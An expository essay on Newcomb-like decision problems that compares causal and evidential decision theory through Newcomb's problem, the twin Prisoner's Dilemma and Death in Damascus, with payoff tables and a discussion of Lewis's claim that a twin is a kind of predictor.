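# Predictors and Twins in Newcomb-like Decision Problems

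## Two ways a choice can be tied to something it does not cause

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which a choice is evidence about an outcome beyond what the choice causes. In most decisions, a choice is evidence about an outcome only because it affects that outcome. A student who studies for an exam, for example, has reason to expect a pass because studying helps. In a Newcomb-like problem, an act can be a sign of good fortune without helping to bring it about. Philosophers disagree over whether such a sign is a reason to act, and this disagreement separates causal decision theory (CDT) from evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent (whoever faces the choice) takes the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under EDT, she takes the act with the highest expected value conditional on her taking it.

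A Newcomb-like problem requires a connection between the choice and an outcome that the choice does not cause. In the best-known cases, the connection is either a predictor, who forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast, or a similar agent, who faces the same problem and decides the same way.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, an agent faces two boxes. She knows that the transparent box holds $1,000 and that the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). She also knows that a very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted she would one-box.

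| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice has a simple argument for it. One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxing seems better. But the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning it does better in every possible state of the world.

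Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or proposed to cheat. Many one-boxers read the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them. A committed two-boxer fully expects the opaque box to be empty, but still thinks it is right to take both because leaving the thousand behind would not put the missing million in the box.

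Nozick also addressed agents who try to be unpredictable by leaving their choice to a random event. If the predictor foresees that an agent will do this, he leaves the opaque box empty.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story and the name.

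In the twin version the agent also knows that the other prisoner thinks as she does. The resemblance can be loose or exact. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the two players are programs with identical source code, and each can detect that the code is the same.

Nozick's 1969 essay contained a dilemma between twins, Steven Brams connected the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem in 1975, and Douglas Hofstadter took up the twin case in 1983. The most convenient payoffs come from Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), which argues that the two puzzles are the same. Lewis replaced the prison terms with money. Each player may take $1,000 or decline it. Declining earns a player nothing but gives the other player $1,000,000. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting, and declining it counts as cooperating.

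| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Each gets $1,000,000 | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | Each gets $1,000 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each entry in the agent's own payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem. A twin who cooperates corresponds to a predictor who fills the box.

### Death in Damascus

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) took the third case from an old tale. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment was for Aleppo. In the passage now known as *Death in Damascus*, they turn the tale into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from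 highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city where he will be.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put the value of the man's life at $1,000 and charge him $1 for the journey. Without the fare, the payoffs are these:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Man flees to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |

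Neither act dominates the other here, and the man benefits only if the predictor is wrong about his choice. Deciding on either city gives him evidence that he would be safer in the other, so an agent who follows CDT has trouble settling on one.

### Prediction, similarity and a shared gene

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, treat all three cases within one framework. They call any part of the agent's surroundings a "dependant" if it acts in line with what she does, or with her way of deciding, without her causing it to. Death, the twin and the predictor in Newcomb's problem are all dependants.

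In prediction-based dependence, a choice is tied to something it does not cause because a predictor forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast. The predictor need not resemble the agent. Nozick suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains. In similarity-based dependence, the choice is tied to the decision of a similar agent, or twin. The twin makes no forecast and may have no opinion about what the agent will do. It works on its own problem and reaches the same decision because it is built like the agent. The two kinds of dependence can overlap, since one way to forecast a person's choice is to build a copy of her and watch it.

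Many correlations between acts and outcomes are of neither kind. In Nozick's example, which he repeated in Gardner's column, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The other did not carry the gene. The son is choosing between graduate school, which he mildly prefers, and professional baseball. He reasons that becoming an academic would show that he has the scholarly tendency, and so probably the gene. He decides to play baseball to avoid dying young.

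Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change who his father is. Suppose that academic life is worth $1,000 more to him than baseball and that escaping the disease is worth $1,000,000. Baseball is then worth $1,000,000 without the gene and $0 with it, while graduate school is worth $1,001,000 without the gene and $1,000 with it. These are again the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, and graduate school dominates.

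In cases of this sort, which philosophers call medical Newcomb problems, the gene causes both the behaviour and the illness. Predictor and twin cases can also involve a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* observes that one can fill in Newcomb's story so that an earlier state of the agent causes both her choice and the forecast, and whatever made the twins alike is likewise a common cause of their two decisions. The cases differ in how much of the agent's reasoning the correlation covers. A good predictor forecasts where her reasoning will end, including any last-minute change of mind, and an exact twin goes through the same change of mind. The gene has no such connection with the son's reasoning. It gives him a general leaning, and it is hard to see why a man who turns down graduate school because of an argument about genes should be any less likely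 to carry the gene. Nozick stipulated that the correlation would hold even so, which seems implausible.

Nozick used the gene case to challenge one-boxers. He asked why, if it is absurd to choose baseball to get good news about one's father, it is sensible to give up $1,000 to get good news about a box. He added that a parallel case alone cannot win the argument, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard and the gene case easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who draws the parallel therefore has to explain why Newcomb's problem is harder.

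### What the two theories advise

Both theories score an act by a weighted average of its possible payoffs, and they differ in the weights. Let a be an act, s a possible state of the world, and u(a, s) the value of the result when the agent does a and the state is s. The evidential score is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states and P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a. The causal score is

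U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

Here do(a), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that an outside intervention sets the act to a and leaves unchanged everything that the act does not influence. If the act has no influence on the state, P(s | do(a)) is P(s), the probability that the agent already gave to s. The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper, for whom V measures how welcome the news of an act would be and U measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. They wrote U using the probabilities of sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then s", following a proposal that Robert Stalnaker made to Lewis in a 1972 letter. Pearl's notation and theirs are equivalent in the cases here.

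In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the opaque box is certainly full given that the agent one-boxes, so V(one-box) = 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is certainly empty, so V(two-box) = 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes.

To calculate the causal score, let q be the agent's probability that the box is full. Her act does not affect the contents, so the same q applies to both options. U(one-box) is $1,000,000 × q, and U(two-box) is $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing therefore scores exactly $1,000 higher for every value of q.

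For the twin dilemma with a perfect copy, let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. None of the arithmetic changes:

| | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, or cooperate with the copy | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × q |
| Two-box, or defect against the copy | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

So an agent who follows EDT one-boxes and cooperates, while an agent who follows CDT two-boxes and defects. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival that Soares and Levinstein defend, recommends the same choices as EDT in both cases but for a different reason. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

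Neither camp has to assume a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that MacDermott and colleagues use, the evidential scores are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* calculated the accuracy below which they would switch to two-boxing, which is 50.05%.

One-boxers point out that people who one-box end up richer. Causal decision theorists grant this but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, so the two-boxer's smaller winnings are no evidence that she chose wrongly. Some people think this reply fails once the predictor is certain to be right, because the agent is then choosing only between a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, disagreed, arguing that even an agent who was certain to find the million would have had $1,000 more had she taken both boxes,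 since certainty about the forecast gives her no influence over it. The central disagreement is whether to judge a choice by what the agent can bring about, which makes the reliability of the tie irrelevant, or by what she can expect, which makes the direction of causation irrelevant.

Death in Damascus does not divide the theories in this way. Both cities have an evidential score of $0 against a perfect predictor, so an agent who follows EDT is indifferent. The causal scores depend on where the man already thinks he is going, so they shift as he makes up his mind.

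### Policies and dependence functions

The calculations above compare single acts, but an agent may also choose partly at random. Her policy is the list of probabilities with which she takes each available act. "One-box for certain" and "one-box with probability 0.7 and two-box with probability 0.3" are both policies. A policy is mixed if it gives more than one act a positive probability.

The man in Damascus shows why someone would want a mixed policy. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to choose his city. If Death can foresee that he will toss a coin but not how it will land, he survives half the time, wherever Death goes. If Death can also foresee how it will land, as in Soares and Levinstein's treatment, the coin does not help him.

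One can also judge a policy ex ante, by asking which policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value when the dependants' behaviour is taken to vary with the policy, so a person who considers committing to two-boxing also considers facing a predictor who expects it. Cooper and colleagues use the idea in an evidential sense, in which the policy is evidence about the dependants whether or not it could still affect them. A causal decision theorist, by contrast, would want to know when the commitment takes place, because if the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can influence the forecast.

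To calculate ex ante values, one has to know how the dependant's behaviour varies with the policy. Cooper and colleagues write this relationship as a dependence function F. In the two-act problems here, if the agent one-boxes or cooperates with probability p, then F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the box or that the twin cooperates.

- For an exact copy, F(p) = p. If the agent cooperates with probability 0.7, so does the copy.
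- For a predictor who is 75% accurate, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. He fills the box with probability 0.75 if she one-boxes and 0.25 if she two-boxes, and the formula averages the two.

With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem or Lewis's version of the twin dilemma, the ex ante value of a policy is $1,000,000 × F(p) + $1,000 × (1 − p), where F(p) is the agent's chance of getting the million and 1 − p is her chance of taking the thousand. This equals $1,000 + $999,000 × p for the exact copy and $251,000 + $499,000 × p for the 75% predictor. Both values increase with p, so the best policy is to cooperate or one-box for certain, which is worth $1,000,000 with the copy and $750,000 with the predictor. Two-boxing for certain against the 75% predictor is worth $251,000.

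Dependence functions need not be straight lines. Cooper and colleagues describe a twin who is more indecisive than the agent and cooperates one time in six when the agent is sure to defect, and five times in six when the agent is sure to cooperate. With a perfect predictor, Nozick's rule about randomisers makes F(p) equal to 1 when p is exactly 1 and 0 for every smaller p, so the function jumps at p = 1.

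F gives the odds on what the dependant does, but not whether the dependant's act matches the agent's on a particular occasion. Two exact copies who each toss their own fair coin to decide have identical policies but act differently half the time, whereas a predictor who can foresee the agent's toss will match the agent every time. With Lewis's payoffs, this difference doesn't affect the expected payoff, because the million and the thousand are added together, but it would matter to someone who would survive only if the two acts differed.

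The two columns of numbers above are the same for a perfect predictor and an exact copy when the agent does not randomise. Other predictors and twins may be noisy, their ties to the agent may have formed at different times, and they may or may not be able to match her choice when she randomises. If the payoffs are the same, should an agent ever decide differently when facing a predictor than when facing a twin?

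## Is a similar agent a kind of predictor?

Lewis held that a twin is a kind of predictor, so an agent should decide the same way when facing either. His argument started from the matching payoffs, but problems with the same payoffs can differ in how the choice bears on the outcome. He therefore also had to show that a fellow prisoner, who forecasts nothing, can fill the predictor's role.

### From predictor to prisoner

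Lewis reduced each prisoner's decision to three conditions: she is offered $1,000, nothing she does now affects whether she also gets a million, and she gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in the third condition, where the million depends on a prediction that she will leave her thousand. Lewis changed Newcomb's third condition step by step until it matched the prisoner's.

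Lewis first argued that the prediction need not come before the choice. In the usual story the predictor fills the box in advance, which makes it vivid that the choice cannot affect the contents. But a forecast made during the choice, or even after it, would leave the problem unchanged, provided that the choice had no influence on the forecast. It could still be called a prediction, since scientists credit a new theory with "predicting" observations that they made long before anyone thought of it. Nozick had already made this point about timing, and Lewis knew of nobody who disputed it.

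Newcomb's problem doesn't require an actual forecast either. Suppose a computer runs some predictive routine and, depending on the result, sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. Nobody forms a belief about the agent, yet she faces the same decision as before. Lewis concluded that the problem needs only a "potentially predictive process", meaning one whose result could justify a forecast if anyone made one.

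His main example of such a process is simulation. To find out whether the agent will take the thousand, one can build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her predicament and see what it does. The replica's choice is just as informative if nobody looks at it. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, so long as its workings correspond to hers. It could also be a poor replica. The most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. If he serves as the replica, the agent receives her million if and only if he leaves his thousand, which is the third condition of the dilemma. The dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

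If this is right, people who one-box because one-boxers tend to get rich hold the same view as people who cooperate because cooperators tend to have cooperative partners. Those who two-box and those who defect also share a view, the one Lewis held. Anyone who wants to two-box against a predictor but cooperate with a twin has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

### How alike the prisoners have to be

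A stranger in the next cell is a poor replica, but Lewis replied that a poor replica is enough, and he calculated how poor it can be. Let A be the agent's probability that the process predicts correctly given that she takes the thousand, and B her probability that it predicts correctly given that she leaves it. Lewis called the average of A and B the average estimated reliability. Let M be the value of the million, and r the value of the thousand divided by M.

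If she leaves the thousand, she gets the million whenever the process is right. If she takes it, she gets the million whenever the process is wrong, and the thousand in any case. The evidential scores are therefore

V(leave) = B × M

V(take) = (1 − A) × M + r × M

EDT favours leaving the thousand when the first score is higher. Dividing by M and rearranging gives A + B > 1 + r, or

(A + B) / 2 > (1 + r) / 2

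CDT favours taking the thousand whatever A and B are, so this inequality marks where the two theories start to disagree. With the usual amounts, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, the same figure that readers of *Scientific American* had found for Newcomb's problem.

The threshold is so low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The quantity A + B − 1, or F(1) − F(0) in terms of the dependence function, is how much higher the probability of the million is if the agent leaves the thousand than if she takes it. The inequality requires only that this difference exceed r. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000, as much as the transparent box.

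Suppose the agent thinks that a stranger has a 60% chance of leaving his thousand if she leaves hers, and a 59% chance if she takes it. Then B is 0.60, A is 0.41 and the average is 0.505, so the stranger's choice predicts hers barely better than a coin flip. Still, the expected payoff under EDT is $600,000 for leaving the thousand and $591,000 for taking it, so EDT and CDT disagree.

With other payoffs the threshold can be much higher. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023), which defends Lewis against his critics, gives an example in which the opaque box holds at most $1,100 and the transparent one $1,000. Here r is about 0.909, so the predictor's reliability has to exceed 0.9545. The paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma has a threshold in between. Both prisoners serve one year if neither confesses and nine if both do. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free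 and the other serves ten. Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the partner does, and the partner's silence saves nine, so r is 1/9 and the threshold is about 0.556.

Below the threshold, taking the thousand is rational on both theories. Lewis called this a "non-problem" but still counted it as a version of Newcomb's problem because it satisfies his conditions. Much of the later dispute depends on whether he was right to count it.

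### Prisoners who predict each other

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had connected the two puzzles by treating the prisoners as predictors, whereas Lewis treated the predictor as a prisoner. Brams described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem and extended the assumption of predictability to both players. One prisoner, the follower, predicts the choice of the other, the leader, and responds in kind. If the follower predicts well enough, the leader has a higher expected payoff from cooperating. This agrees with metagame theory, in which players choose rules for responding to one another instead of simple acts. Brams also discussed the result's relevance to arms races.

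Much depends on whether the follower is willing to match the leader's choice. With Lewis's payoffs, a self-interested follower who foresaw that the leader would cooperate would defect, taking his thousand as well as the million. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour 2017), a later paper, uses a related model in which one player predicts the other's choice and acts on the prediction. It excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma because the predictor does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so a prediction would not change his choice.

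Newcomb's problem fits their model if the predictor wants to be right, and their formula for the accuracy at which the predicted player should change her choice gives Lewis's number, 0.5005. The formula divides the gap between her two payoffs when the predictor is wrong ($1,001,000) by the sum of that gap and the gap between her two payoffs when he is right ($999,000). But a predictor needs some motive for acting on his forecast, whereas a twin matches the agent just by pursuing its own interests.

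*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) builds prediction into games in which the players move in turn. In its simplest example, Peter can walk away, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, for 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In standard game theory Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. Fourny and colleagues assume instead that the players foresee the whole course of the game, and they rule out any outcome that a player who foresaw it would have avoided. Peter would have avoided being cheated, so the players cannot have foreseen that outcome. That leaves Mary only cooperation, so Peter trusts her. When no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the procedure always leaves exactly one outcome, and no other outcome is better for both players. The result depends entirely on the assumption of foresight,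 since Peter has already trusted Mary by the time she moves, and a two-boxer in her place would cheat. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge this, and they regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational but disagreeing about whether to hold the past fixed while choosing.

### Matching without resemblance

The causal decision theorist Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. He accepted that a dilemma between psychological twins is one. His counterexample was a prisoner who is nearly certain that she and the other player will choose the same way, but whose reasons for expecting the other player's choice are independent of her reasons for expecting her own.

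Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she will take the thousand and, separately, 99% sure that the other prisoner will take his. The probability that they choose alike is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But her leaving the thousand would be no evidence about his choice, so the chance that he leaves his would still be 1%. Leaving has an expected value of $10,000 and taking has one of $11,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking. In Newcomb's problem, a match has to be likely whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, but here it is likely only if she takes the thousand.

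Badici accepts the example but denies that it undermines Lewis's view, because Lewis takes a good replica to be someone who reasons as the agent does, not just someone who makes the same choice. The reply succeeds, since Lewis's own measure already classifies the case correctly. A is 0.99 and B is 0.01, so their average is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Badici overreaches, though, in suggesting that Sobel's two kinds of case would have coincided if he had defined near-certainty in terms of similar reasoning. Similar reasoning makes one person's choice a guide to another's only to the extent that reasoning determines both choices. As Lewis remarked in a footnote, two people can be alike in tending to choose at random, and then one's choice is a poor guide to the other's, however similar they are.

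### What each prisoner has to believe

José Luis Bermúdez made a more ambitious objection in 2013, arguing that the beliefs that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stop it from being a prisoner's dilemma.

In Bermúdez's argument, the other prisoner corresponds to the predictor. His choice can serve as a forecast of the agent's only if the two are reliable replicas of each other. The agent must also be confident that they are, because in Newcomb's problem she knows that the million depends on a forecast of her choice. But then she must regard two of the four outcomes, those in which one prisoner takes the thousand and the other leaves it, as "to all intents and purposes impossible". Bermúdez argued that a player in a genuine prisoner's dilemma has to take all four outcomes seriously.

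Badici replies that Lewis never required so much confidence. The other prisoner's choice need only be some evidence about the agent's, and with Lewis's payoffs very weak evidence is enough. In the example of the stranger with the 60% and 59% chances, all four outcomes are possible and the two theories still disagree. This refutes the claim that no prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem.

It is also unclear whether near-perfect replicas fall outside the dilemma. Bermúdez restated his argument in a 2015 collection, and a review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that on the usual view rational players can reach only one of the four outcomes, mutual defection, yet nobody infers that they are not playing a game. A perfect predictor also rules out the corresponding two outcomes in Newcomb's problem, so if their absence dissolves one puzzle,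 it ought to dissolve the other. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also found Bermúdez's argument unsound. Pettit (1988), in *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem*, had accepted Lewis's identification of the two problems, with the qualification that the dilemma is an unexploitable version.

Bermúdez was nevertheless right to ask what the players believe. A referee made a similar point to Badici, that an agent in a Newcomb problem must know that the other's choice is predictive of her own. Badici answers that it is enough for the prisoners to know that they are both rational and in symmetrical circumstances. This does not seem to be enough, because a prisoner may know both things and be convinced that rational people defect. If she imagines herself cooperating, she will attribute it to a lapse on her part and still expect the other to defect. For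 her, A + B is 1, so the theories do not disagree.

It is defensible to claim that every dilemma with the right payoffs satisfies Lewis's three conditions, but only because a "potentially predictive process" may predict next to nothing. The further claim that every such dilemma sets EDT against CDT is false. Badici concedes that if a Newcomb problem must involve a conflict between the two theories, some dilemmas do not qualify. This second claim is the one that matters for deciding what to do, and whether the two theories conflict in a given dilemma depends on how much the agent thinks the other's choice varies with hers.

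### A partner with aims of his own

Bermúdez also objected that Newcomb's problem is not a strategic choice, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard example of one. In a strategic choice, the agent faces someone who is also deciding, and each has to consider what the other will do. In a parametric choice, only the agent decides, and her surroundings determine everything else. Bermúdez argued that the predictor in Newcomb's problem in effect knows what the agent will do, does not really choose, and has no preferences over the outcomes.

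Badici disputes all three. He argues that a reliable predictor can be wrong, and so need not know what the agent will do. The predictor also chooses, because he could have done otherwise and the agent's act does not cause his prediction. And the predictor has preferences, because he would rather be right.

The first answer is convincing. The second suits a human predictor, but Lewis had already replaced him with a machine. The third gives the predictor the wrong preferences for a prisoners' dilemma. A predictor who wants to be right will fill the box if he expects one-boxing and leave it empty if he expects two-boxing, while a prisoner does better by taking his thousand whatever the other prisoner does. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, held that Newcomb's problem becomes a dilemma only if the predictor, too, would prefer correctly predicting one-boxing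 to correctly predicting two-boxing. A predictor who cares only about accuracy has no such preference.

So the puzzles often differ when considered as games between two parties. This weakens Lewis's claim less than it may seem to, because his claim concerned the decision each prisoner faces. An agent following CDT takes the thousand whatever the other party wants, and one following EDT needs only A and B to decide. The other party's motives affect how she estimates those numbers. She can consult a predictor's record, but with a fellow prisoner she has to think about his incentives.

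Susan Hurley argued in 1991 that the prisoners' motives distinguish their situation from Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises her view, each prisoner knows that the other is rational and how the other ranks the outcomes. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and together they can achieve it, so each can see cooperating as her part in a joint action. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no such partner. Hurley suspected that this collective power, rather than evidential reasoning, makes cooperation attractive, and that one-boxing appeals to people who wrongly imagine that they share a similar power with the predictor.

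Badici does not discuss Hurley, and his replies do not answer her objection. She gives a reason to cooperate that does not rest on correlation, so someone could consistently two-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less certain that the reason is a good one, because neither prisoner can make the other cooperate, and a causal decision theorist who judges each act by its own effects will still defect.

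*Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) disputes a different part of Lewis's paper, its closing claim that dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life" and that nobody can therefore dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy. Woodward replied that the common dilemmas are repeated. Nations set trade barriers against each other year after year, legislators trade votes on many bills, and two competing manufacturers repeatedly set prices. In a repeated dilemma, defecting every time is no longer the obvious choice for an egoist. Woodward also doubted that the predictor is an egoist. He could infer at most that the predictor wants the agent to get something but not everything.

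When a dilemma is repeated, a choice today can influence what the partner does next time, which Lewis's second condition excludes. Woodward therefore has a good case that many everyday dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Badici, who endorses the view that Newcomb problems are ubiquitous, does not answer it. But the case does not apply to Lewis's argument about a dilemma that two people face once. Woodward tried to extend it by noting that Nozick's predictor has a long record of success, which makes the agent's game the last of a series. However, the record is there to show that the predictor is accurate, and the agent has no later round to influence.

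### When the twins' payoffs differ

A predictor need not face the choice he predicts. Nozick's graduate student from another planet has no boxes to open, and Brams and Kilgour apply their model to adversaries, such as Iran and Israel in 2015, who rank the possible outcomes differently. A twin, however, must be in the same situation as the agent. Lewis specified that the replica should be in a replica of the agent's predicament, and Badici relies on "perfectly symmetric circumstances" when he treats one prisoner's choice as predictive of the other's. The dilemma itself does not guarantee this symmetry, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two players are still in a dilemma if each ranks the four outcomes in the usual order, even if the sums at stake are quite different.

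Suppose, then, that the agent's payoffs stay as they were, but her twin can take $500,000 instead of $1,000. The twin's payoffs are now these:

| | Agent leaves her $1,000 | Agent takes her $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Twin leaves its $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Twin takes its $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |

The twin still does better by taking the money whatever the agent does, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But r is now 0.5 for the twin, which raises its threshold to 0.75, while the agent's threshold is still 0.5005.

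Suppose the twin is an inexact copy that, in the original game, matched the agent's choice 70% of the time whichever way she chose. Both follow EDT and start from that figure. For the agent, leaving the thousand scores $700,000 and taking it scores $301,000, so she should leave it. For the twin, leaving its $500,000 scores $700,000 and taking it scores $300,000 + $500,000 = $800,000, so by the same reasoning it should take the money.

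An agent who works through her twin's calculation will notice that the 70% figure came from a game in which both players had the same amount to gain, so she can no longer rely on it. She now expects the twin to take its money whatever she does, and if so, even under EDT she should take her $1,000. Against a predictor who is right 70% of the time and acts on his forecasts, she should still one-box under EDT, however much the predictor is paid, because the expected value of one-boxing is $700,000, compared with $301,000 for two-boxing.

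Other values give the twin these choices under EDT:

| Twin's reward for taking | Twin's threshold | Matches 70% of the time | Matches 90% of the time | Always matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| $500,000 | 0.75 | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| $2,000,000 | None below 1 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |

In the middle row, a better copy still matches the agent after the change, because its calculations still favour the same choice. In the bottom row, no degree of similarity helps, because the twin prefers $2,000,000 from mutual defection to $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation and so no longer faces a dilemma. If both players follow CDT, they take the money in every row. Their choices still match, but this gives neither player a reason to choose differently.

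Lewis could describe all this as a fall in the replica's reliability, and his formula would then yield the right choice. But the replica became less reliable because of a change in payoffs that don't appear in the agent's own table. An agent who depends on a twin has to consider the twin's situation as well as its character, because the two share a way of choosing based on circumstances.

The twin's circumstances need to match the agent's only where they bear on the decision. Doubling all the twin's payoffs leaves r unchanged, and should leave the choice unchanged if value is proportional to money. The circumstances also need to match only as the twin sees them. A simulation inside a predictor's computer will never spend any money, but it can mirror the agent if it believes it is choosing between the same two boxes.

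Work on Hofstadter's idea of superrationality has the same limit. Superrational players assume that identical reasoning will lead them to identical choices, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike and pick the best. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) treats symmetrical payoffs as necessary for the players to reason identically. *Superrational types* (2018) also keeps to symmetrical games, because in other games two acts with the same name can lead to results that the players value very differently. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the idea to players with unequal payoffs, who choose without seeing each other's moves, by assuming that each player would know the other's strategy whatever the two of them did. The prediction happens "in another room" instead of in the past, which fits Lewis's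 view that timing is inessential. But prediction now links the players, and they no longer need to be alike.

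## Causal decision theory: the same choice in the moment, different preparations

Someone who follows CDT doesn't need to settle whether a twin is a kind of predictor before she chooses. By the time she acts, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the twin is deciding in its own cell. She can't influence the box's contents or the twin's choice, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against her twin. The predictor and the twin can call for different behaviour only earlier, while she can still affect what the predictor will read or what the twin will be like.

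### The case for taking the thousand

Causal decision theorists, or causalists, argue from dominance. Whatever the predictor or the twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traced their disagreement with one-boxers to two kinds of "if" sentence. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which is true of nearly everyone who takes one box, while two-boxers rely on "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". The second sentence is true only if we don't "back-track", which means reasoning from a different choice back to a different character and so to a different forecast. Two-boxers don't back-track because the agent is choosing what to do now and can no longer affect what the predictor saw in her.

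This reasoning is hardest to defend when the twin is an exact copy. If the agent and her twin are the same deterministic program with the same inputs, they cannot act differently, yet the dominance argument compares cooperating with defecting while holding the twin's choice fixed. A causalist can answer that deliberation always involves imagining acts one will not perform, and that one imagines them by changing the act and holding fixed everything it does not influence. This answer is coherent, but it requires the agent to give weight to outcomes she knows will not occur.

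### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis's title, "Why Ain'cha Rich?", is the one-boxers' taunt, because one-boxers end up rich. The usual reply is that the set-up rewards irrationality. Lewis's version is that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept the moral of this reply, that a good enough predictor can always arrange for irrational people to end up rich.

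To his regret, he concluded that they do not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, people who one-box will almost certainly find a million, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The same happens if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two options tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so the options do not tie. Such a predictor is therefore impossible. A follower of EDT never expects the irrational choice to pay more, and she can consistently treat the two-boxers' poverty as evidence against them. Lewis called this a standoff. A later paper, *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the taunt leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

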